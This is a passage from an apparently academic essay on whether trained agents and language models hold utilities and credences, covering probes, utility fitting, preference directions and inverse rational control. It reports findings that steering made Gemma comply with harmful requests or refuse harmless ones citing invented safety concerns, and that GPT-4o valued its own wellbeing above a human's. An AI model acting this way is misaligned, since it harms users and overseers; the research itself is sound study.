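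### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

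The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

For the internal tests, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. A nonlinear probe used them to predict what was in each square:

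- Before the reasoning, the probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, against 39.1% for a linear probe.
- It recognised the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess was less than two squares away on average.
- After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%.

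Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, which the decoder did 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 25% for one move and 0.1% for five, but a decoder could beat that by learning only that routes often run straight. Arghal and colleagues suggest that, with reasoning, the model's activations come to encode less about the map and the longer plan and more about the next move.

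They also compared the model's moves with its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to aim for the goal. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because a wrong move can happen to be optimal on an inaccurate map. Overall, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough record of what the model believed. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

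The evidence that the model uses these states is weak. Changing one layer's activations at the positions the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The researchers probed for where the goal was and what the model would do, but not for how much utility it assigned to reaching the goal.

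### One objective or many tendencies

Researchers disagree about whether trained agents contain an explicit objective, meaning a stored standard for comparing possible futures. Training may instead leave an agent with a collection of tendencies, each of which activates more strongly in some circumstances than in others.

The best evidence for an explicit objective is how the Sokoban network builds plans. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends paths from both. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When they cut the connections between the competing directions, both paths stayed active. They compare the path activations to Q-values and conclude that the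 agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning.

This is strong evidence that the agent plans towards the targets, but weaker evidence for a utility. The path activations don't get smaller as a path gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward. The agent tends to take short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The activations also mix what is desirable with what is possible. A wall makes a path's activation negative because the agent can't go through it, regardless of how much the agent values the other side.

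The maze agent provides the best evidence for a collection of tendencies. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how soon the reward comes. In the blog post, Turner and colleagues describe a mouse that went four squares out of its way for cheese near the top right but wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from that corner. They infer that the network has several goal circuits instead of a single mistaken goal. The language model's attraction to useless keys is also consistent with a collection of tendencies.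 Arghal and colleagues suggest that it comes from an association between keys and progress in games.

But an agent with one objective can also behave differently in different circumstances. A mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner, and weighed them against the distance, would go to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. It might use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the number of steps. It might also be less confident that a yellow patch far from the corner was cheese, because it had seen cheese only near the corner. These explanations attribute the oddities to the mouse's beliefs and keep its goals simple. The statistics can't rule them out, and the editing experiments didn't trace how the network turns the location of the cheese into a decision.

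Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer to what an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and one can always describe its goal in more detail. Probing the agent's internal states doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to specify which goals the probe should distinguish. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a probe has found an agent's one true goal. But an experimenter can rule out some descriptions by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. If two descriptions lead to the same predictions for every situation the experimenter can create and every edit to the network, the experimenter may not need to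 choose between them.

An agent with an explicit objective should also be able to combine it with other objectives before planning. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can plan a route to a big cheese and a small blue one, or to the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals first and then planned, it would collect all three. An observer could activate two goals in a network and check whether it averages the routes or plans a new one. Mini and colleagues combined two edits, one that made the mouse ignore the cheese and one that drew it to the top-right corner, and both worked at once. But both edits favoured the corner, so the mouse never had to find a new route that served two goals.

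To count as a utility, a state would also have to trade off correctly against costs. Suppose a Sokoban agent has one box and two targets, and each step costs 0.1. The near target is worth 1 and takes 6 steps, while the far one is worth 2 and takes 14, so the far target has the higher net value, 0.6 against 0.4. If an observer finds the state that represents the far target's worth and gradually lowers that worth, the agent should switch to the near target when it falls below 1.8. If the observer instead adds a wall that makes the far route four steps longer, the agent should also switch, but the state should stay at 2. The agent in the Sokoban studies did not need to learn such a state, because its training rewarded every target equally.

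## Preferences in language models

A language model can compare any two outcomes that a sentence can describe, whereas a maze or a puzzle offers an agent only a few outcomes to choose between. An observer can therefore collect thousands of the model's choices, fit utilities to them, and look for those utilities in its activations.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt gave two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with a single letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order.

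500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them. They started with random pairs and fitted rough utilities, then kept adding pairs that seemed close in utility and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². It assumes that the model draws a utility for each outcome at every comparison and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

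$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.30, and a coffee mug has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.34. The difference between the means is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If a parrot has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the mug 95% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. Such predictions are the main test of the method.

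Because the model's answers are noisy, how often it chooses each of two outcomes that are certain indicates how far apart their utilities are, as well as which it prefers. If it always chose the better one, its choices would reveal only their order.

Some of the inconsistency isn't random. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a bias towards the letter A that decides only close cases would produce the same pattern. Either way, $3,000 and the car are probably close in utility for GPT-4o, though the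 variances partly measure the bias towards A.

### Cycles, gambles and exchange rates

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices between pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and their probability was below 1% for the largest models.

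A ranking without cycles could still have the wrong spacing between outcomes, which gambles can check. If the kayak is worth 1.0 and the mug 0.2, a coin toss between them should be worth 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to descriptions of gambles, and compared each with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which it should equal under expected utility theory. The error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (the correlation was −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. These results are better evidence for utilities than the ranking alone, but the correlations show only that higher-scoring models come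 closer to satisfying the theory.

The most publicised results were exchange rates. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The choices behind these ratios may be less extreme than the ratios suggest. Suppose the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then ten to one, because 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46. But if each utility has a variance of 0.32, the model would choose Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives only 72% of the time.

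To look for utilities inside the models, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read the outcome. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes predicted choices little better than chance. In Llama-3.3-70B, they did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The larger model's activations therefore contain the information needed to predict its choices, but perhaps only because they represent what each outcome is about.

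### Framing and stability

A standard objection is that the answers may depend on how someone asks. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, with reworded questions, and after long passages about software bugs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes this stability under changes of form but argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which it is deployed. Translation and typing errors don't test for this. In an extreme example from Mazeika and colleagues, telling a model to answer as Bernie Sanders or as Donald Trump produced two sets of utilities with a correlation of only 0.13.

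The wording also leaves open what the model already assumes about the world, which matters for separating utilities from credences. Each outcome is an observation about the world, and its value depends on those assumptions. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to "cancer has been cured". The fitted numbers therefore already contain credences, as utilities do in Jeffrey's theory.

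Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, raise a more serious problem. Someone who would rather have a kayak than a parrot should also rather have a better kayak than a parrot. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying whatever made the outcome good or bad. After checking the versions, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders and compared every step with 30 other statements. A model passed on a ladder and a comparison statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

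| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved coherence at every model size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Random variation probably doesn't explain most of the dips, since the researchers ran the models at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. But a model that ranks the better kayak below the ordinary one may just have an odd but consistent utility function. It contradicts itself only if it also chooses the better kayak when it compares the two directly.

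These results are compatible with the 92% accuracy for GPT-4o. Two outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both a coffee mug and a devastating asteroid are usually far apart, so a coarse ranking predicts most choices between them. It would often misorder neighbouring steps on a ladder, which are close together. A model's utilities may therefore be reliable only for large differences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related failure when language models estimated the exact amounts a person would pay for various items. No single utility function could reproduce the estimates. Those were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they bear only indirectly on a model's own.

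### A preference direction

Gilg and colleagues tested for an evaluation more directly. They offered a model two tasks at a time, and the model completed whichever it chose. The pool of 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the task's description.

On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The control probe, which used a text encoder's summary of each task, did worse on both models, especially on new topics. So the probes used information beyond what was in the encoder's summaries, though those summaries alone predicted the utilities fairly well.

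Gilg and colleagues next tested whether the probe's score for a task changes when only the model's evaluation of the task changes. Prompts such as "You adore cheese" changed how often the model chose tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores moved with the choices (correlation about 0.95). When a prompt expressed love for cheese and boredom with maths, the probe still tracked how the model treated a maths problem about cheese. They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a particular subject. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's score rose most for the one about that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

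They then gave Gemma an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and despises helpful work. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant response to each on the model's behalf, and read the probe at the end of the response:

| Average score of harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
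| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The sign changed for Gemma but not for the encoder, although the encoder read the same conversations, including the description of the evil character. This suggests that Gemma's activations reflect how the current character rates a task and not just what the task is. But the gap between harmful and harmless tasks clearly reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. At the end of the request, and in Qwen at both points, it shrank towards zero without reversing.

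Gilg and colleagues got their most dramatic result from steering. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. When the change was 6% of the activations' average length, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and when the direction was reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. This worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering on only one task had a smaller effect, mostly when the direction was subtracted, perhaps because the model already rated most ordinary tasks highly. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large swing.

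A direction that merely made a task more noticeable could also produce this swing, and Gilg and colleagues don't rule that out. Their experiments without a choice between tasks make it less plausible as a full explanation. Pushing Gemma in the positive direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65%. Pushing it in the negative direction made it refuse some harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns. A strong positive push sometimes made it refuse tasks and describe them as beneath it, which suggests that the direction affects a general attitude and not only willingness to comply.

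The same steering methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe had predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Either Qwen doesn't use the direction that the probe found, or steering a single layer works poorly on a model with its architecture.

### Truth on the same direction

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on choices between tasks, but it also tended to score true statements higher than false ones. They tested it on 500 of each, all about facts that both models reliably got right. The average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

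Someone who trained a probe on true and false sentences could therefore have found a direction close to this one and called it a credence. A helpful assistant is supposed to give true answers, so a model that rates true statements as better things to say will separate them from false ones, even if the rating is not a degree of belief. Gilg and colleagues mention a similar result by Lu, Song and Wang, who found one axis in another model that controls both its value judgements and its judgements about whether statements are true.

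Persona prompts can help to distinguish credence from evaluation. The probe had scored true statements above false ones, but when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the probe scored false statements higher by nearly as much. The prompt gives the model no evidence that the facts have changed, but it changes which statements suit the character, so the reversal fits a direction that represents evaluation. This is weaker support than the reversal for harmful tasks, because an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's scores in one of the tests.

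The overlap makes this probe's scores hard to interpret. If it gives a high score to "The machine is sound", the model may believe that the machine is sound, favour saying so, or regard a sound machine as good news. A truth probe's scores could be ambiguous in the same way. Before treating either probe's score as a credence or a utility, the observer would need cases where what is likely differs from what is good, such as one with strong evidence of an expensive fault.

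### What carries over between personas

When Gilg and colleagues applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under the evil prompt, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe had tracked only the default assistant's utilities, the correlation would have been about −0.15, which is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The probe's predictions were still weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

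The experiments covered seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. In all 42 combinations, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did, but its errors were biased towards the persona it was trained on. Steering transferred more completely. On average across the six non-default personas, steering on both tasks moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could make even the evil persona choose helpful tasks, so the direction doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

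Training a character into the weights gave mixed results. A probe on an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B did carry over to versions trained to have other characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the assistant's. An observer who has found a preference direction in one version of a model can't assume that it still works after further training. (Whether any of these preferences belong to the model or only to its characters is a question for "Which reading counts as the agent's own attitude".)

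### Preferences as incentives

Some evidence suggests that fitted utilities influence what language models do outside forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions are still about which outcome is best, only without a list of options. They don't test whether a model would work for the outcome it prefers, as a person who wants something usually will.

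Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models put more effort into a task when a preferred outcome depends on it. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: political policies, and saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9% accuracy for every model in every domain.

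The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

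If the utilities acted as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any task. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
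| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could detect it. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays increased the effect. Offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing.

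Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the standard method doesn't find desires that motivate a model as equivalent preferences would motivate an animal. Their results fit that conclusion, but low credences could also explain them. Suppose extra effort raises a model's chance of winning by 0.1 but lowers its utility by 0.05. The effort is worthwhile for an outcome worth 1, which adds 0.1 to the expected utility of trying harder, but not for an outcome worth 0.2, which adds only 0.02. If the model's credence in the sponsor's promise is only 0.1, these gains fall to 0.01 and 0.002, and neither outcome justifies the effort. A model that recognised that the competition was fictional could therefore have genuine utilities and still ignore the prize. The effect of harmful outcomes doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model trained to avoid assisting with harm might react to the description without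 believing it.

Evidence that models' preferences predict their behavior in other tasks is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how the same models would play the final round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. For the other player's payoff and the effect on a shared environment, the size and direction of the error depended on the game and the model.

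### Which standards the evidence meets

The preference direction is the best candidate so far for a utility inside a language model, but the evidence for it differs between the two models where Gilg and colleagues studied it most closely.

| Standard | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts choices on new tasks and topics | Met | Met |
| Changes when the model's evaluation changes | Met | Partly met: no reversal for harmful tasks |
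| Changes choices when steered | Met | No comparable effect found |
| Influences behaviour outside the choice task | Only shown with steering | Not shown |

The evidence is weakest for the last standard. Steering Gemma changes how it answers ordinary requests, so the direction can affect later computations. But steering may be stronger than anything the model produces by itself, and it doesn't show that the direction normally affects how hard the model works or what it tries to bring about. Zhou and Ackerman looked for such an effect without steering and didn't find one, but they used other models and didn't examine activations.

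An observer could combine the two experiments by reading the direction while Gemma processes the sponsor's offer. If the score rose for a preferred outcome but the essay got no better, Gemma would be registering the outcome as good without working towards it. If the score didn't rise, the fitted utility might describe only how Gemma answers when asked to choose. Neither result would show whether Gemma believed the offer, so the observer would need a separate measure of its credence that the sponsor would pay.

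## Separating credence from utility by combining behaviour with internals

Many combinations of credences and utilities fit the same choices, and a direction in an agent's activations can mix the two. An observer who has both the choices and the activations can use each to interpret the other. Neuroscientists do this with a method called inverse rational control. They use an animal's behaviour to calculate what it probably believed at each moment, then look for those beliefs in its neural activity. Since nobody knows an animal's real beliefs, they first tested the method on artificial agents.

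### Inverse rational control

The method assumes that an agent is rational given its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, told April Cashin-Garbutt in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021) that by "rational" he means "optimal but for the wrong model". The inspection agent that misjudges its sensor is rational in this sense, because inspecting would be its best choice if its credence of 0.2 were correct.

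In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an agent that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box at random and later disappears, and the box's colour is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The agent can wait, walk, or press a button to open a box. It gains 1 unit of utility from food, and loses 0.3 for each button press and 0.2 for each step.

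The task was a POMDP, and the agent chose its actions rationally but was wrong about some of the task's probabilities. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 at each time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring the colours, one step after emptying the box the agent therefore had credence 0.2 that it held food again, when the real chance was 0.15. After a long wait, its credence would settle at 0.67, when the real chance was 0.75.

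The observer knows the rules of the task and sees everything the agent observes and does, but doesn't know its assumptions or its costs. Together these make up a set of parameters, θ. The observer looks for the values that make the agent's actions, *a*, most probable given its observations, *o*:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \Pr(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid o_1, \dots, o_T, \theta)$$

For each candidate θ, a computer calculates the value *Q* of every action in every belief state. The model treats the agent as noisily rational, with choice probabilities proportional to *e*<sup>*Q*/τ</sup>, where τ measures the amount of noise. The computer then alternates between estimating the agent's beliefs using the current θ and improving θ using those beliefs. This gives the observer an estimate of the agent's costs and of its beliefs at every moment.

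With 5,000 time steps of behaviour, Wu and colleagues recovered parameters close to the agent's own, and the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. But the fitted agent expected food to appear more often and last longer than the real agent did. It also had a higher penalty for pressing the button, which offset this error, so the two agents pressed it about equally often. As a result, summary statistics of the behaviour barely showed the errors in the fitted credences and utilities.

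This kind of exchange is common. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne report in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* that fitted parameters are often highly correlated when a model combines subjective values with noisy choice. In the simplest case, doubling every reward and doubling τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Wu and colleagues avoid that case by fixing the reward for food at 1.

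### Looking for the inferred beliefs in a network

The same group built on this work in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). Pitkow says they trained an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then searched its activity for those beliefs.

The group looks for three relationships, which it calls encoding, recoding and decoding. Encoding is how the activity represents the inferred beliefs. Recoding is how the activity changes over time, since each new belief should follow from the previous one and the latest evidence. Decoding is how the activity leads to actions. The group recovered the network's internal model and reward function from behaviour, and found activity that changed from moment to moment in the way the inferred beliefs required.

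Recoding is a stricter test than a probe's score. The networks with random connections that Hennig and colleagues built would have failed it, because their activity revealed belief states but settled too slowly. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow cites parallel dynamics as the reason to be confident that the method has captured the right computations. But parallel dynamics are only a correlation, so an observer who can edit the network should also intervene on it.

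The method can separate credences from utilities only because the observer makes assumptions that choices alone don't support. The observer assumes that the agent is rational given its model. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that researchers often assume this but can't take it for granted. The observer also assumes that the family of models being considered includes the agent's, and that pressing the button reduces the agent's utility by the same amount whether or not the box contains food. Without this last assumption, the observer could explain the same choices by attributing to the agent a higher credence in food and proportionally smaller payoffs when food is present, as with Savage's theorem.

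Other papers relax some of the requirements. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) handles agents whose noisy observations the observer can't see, but keeps the assumptions about rationality and the family of models. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) requires no prior knowledge of the agent's mechanisms or its environment. It fits a set of internal states that take in sensory information and determine actions, and the fitted model can reproduce an artificial agent's behaviour exactly. The observer would still have to divide those states into credences and utilities.

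### Varying the evidence and the stakes

Two interpretations fit all the inspection agent's choices. In the original, its credence in a fault is 0.2, and it gains 9 by inspecting a faulty machine and loses 1 by inspecting a sound one. In the rival, its credence is 0.4, the gain is 4.5 and the loss is 1.33.

Suppose the agent is a trained network that receives both sensor readings and payoffs. The observer runs it many times, changing the readings in some runs and the payoffs in others, and finds two directions in its activations. One tracks an "evidence state", which changes when the sensor rattles again but not when the cost of a breakdown rises from 10 to 15, and the other tracks a "stakes state", which changes only with that cost. The evidence state is a natural candidate for a credence, and the stakes state for a utility.

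Varying the stakes is necessary because quantities other than credence also respond to evidence. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that signals in many parts of the mouse brain reflect what the animal expects before it sees a stimulus. The researchers consider the objection that some of these signals might be preparation for a movement, and reply that the name matters less than the signals' properties, such as predicting the animal's choices. But a credence multiplied by a payoff would also predict choices. In language models, too, one direction can carry both truth and preference.

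A transplant at two different costs, like the one described earlier, can then test how the agent uses the evidence state. If an inspection costs 3 instead of 1, the expected gain at a credence of 0.2 is −1.0, so the agent skips the inspection. Transplanting the evidence state from a run with two rattles, where the credence is 0.36, raises the expected gain to 0.6, so the agent should inspect. If an inspection costs 4, the same transplant raises the expected gain only to −0.4, so the agent should still skip.

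Richens and colleagues object that such experiments can be circular. An observer who expects an edited agent to act sensibly on its new state already assumes that the agent's behaviour depends on a model of the world. The objection is weaker against an exact prediction that could have failed. This prediction would have failed if the transplant had the same effect at both costs.

If the experiments succeed, they count against any interpretation on which the agent's credence never changes and each rattle makes faults more important to it. They don't yet decide between 0.2 and 0.4. The log-odds of a fault under the two interpretations are:

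| Situation | Original interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One rattle | −1.39 (credence 0.20) | −0.41 (credence 0.40) |
| Two rattles | −0.58 (credence 0.36) | 0.41 (credence 0.60) |
| One rattle, breakdown costs 15 | −1.39 (credence 0.20) | −0.41 (credence 0.40) |

The rival log-odds are always 0.98 higher, so both columns move by the same amount when the evidence changes and stay still when the stakes change. The transplant doesn't help either, because the rival payoffs cancel the difference in credence.

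### What fixes the scale

Anyone who decodes a number from a network therefore has to justify how they read its scale, as well as what they take it to represent. Pitkow uses the term "linking hypothesis" for an assumption about how neural activity represents a belief, and notes that the activity might represent a probability, the logarithm of a probability, or samples from a distribution. A probe's reading of −1.39 means a credence of 0.2 only if the network stores log-odds in natural-log units, with zero meaning a credence of 0.5.

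We can work out the units of the evidence state from how much it changes when the agent gets new evidence. A rattle should add 0.81 to the log-odds of a fault whatever the agent believed before. If the evidence state rises by 1.62 with every rattle, it probably stores twice the log-odds.

To find the zero, the observer can look at how the state changes when no evidence comes in. Suppose nobody can inspect or repair the machine for a few days, but it can still develop faults. After a morning with a rattle, the evidence state moves overnight from −1.39 to −1.10, and after a silent morning it moves from −3.99 to −2.45. On the original scale, the credence rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and from 0.018 to 0.080, and both changes imply that a sound machine has a 1 in 16 chance of developing a fault overnight. On the rival scale, the credence rises from 0.40 to 0.47 and from 0.05 to 0.19, which imply chances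 of about 12% and 15%. For the rival scale to be right, the agent would have to think that a sound machine's risk tonight depended on whether the sensor had rattled that morning. If the agent assumes a constant risk, the original scale is right.

Other uses of the evidence state can provide a further check. If the network also uses it to predict whether another reading that morning will be a rattle, the predicted probability should be 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). This is 0.50 if the credence *p* is 0.2 and 0.60 if it is 0.4. The prediction doesn't depend on payoffs, so rescaling the utilities doesn't remove this difference.

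The stakes state also provides evidence. On the original interpretation, the gain from catching a fault is nine times the loss from a wasted inspection, compared with about 3.4 times on the rival one. The observer can compare the gain with the loss only if the network represents both on the same scale. If the network used a single stored number for the cost of an inspection in its calculations for both faulty and sound machines, that would be some evidence for the original interpretation, because the rival needs two different costs.

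### An agent that stores only products

Some agents store no separate credence or utility for these tests to find. For example, an agent might get a new machine every morning and keep only two numbers to decide whether to inspect it. The first is its credence in a fault multiplied by the gain from catching it, and the second is its credence that the machine is sound multiplied by the loss from a wasted inspection. Both start at 0.9. If the machine rattles, the agent multiplies them by 2 and 0.89, which gives 1.8 and 0.8. If the machine is silent, it multiplies them by 0.18 and 1.09 instead. It inspects if the first number is larger.

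This agent makes exactly the same choices as one that computes a credence and looks up its payoffs. An observer can factor 1.8 into a credence of 0.2 and a payoff of 9, or a credence of 0.4 and a payoff of 4.5, and nothing else in the agent favours either. Editing the number changes what the agent does, but the edit can be described equally well as a change in credence or in payoff.

A linear probe could still appear to find a credence, because it can learn to divide the stored number by 9, which gives the right answer as long as the payoffs stay the same. Retraining the agent for machines whose breakdowns cost 15 would reveal the mistake. The stored number after a rattle would then be 2.8, and the old probe would give a credence of 0.31, even though the evidence is the same.

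Keeping the same machine overnight would make the agent easier to interpret. To allow for new faults, the agent would have to multiply the product for a sound machine by 0.9375 and add 0.5625 times that product's old value to the product for a faulty machine. If the observer assumes that the agent uses a constant risk of new faults, the factor of 0.9375 implies a risk of 0.0625. Since 0.5625 is 9 × 0.0625, the gain must be nine times the loss. The observer could then divide 1.8 by nine to get 0.2, compare it with 0.8, and recover the credence of 0.2, although the agent never computes it.

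### Why new stakes require more than products

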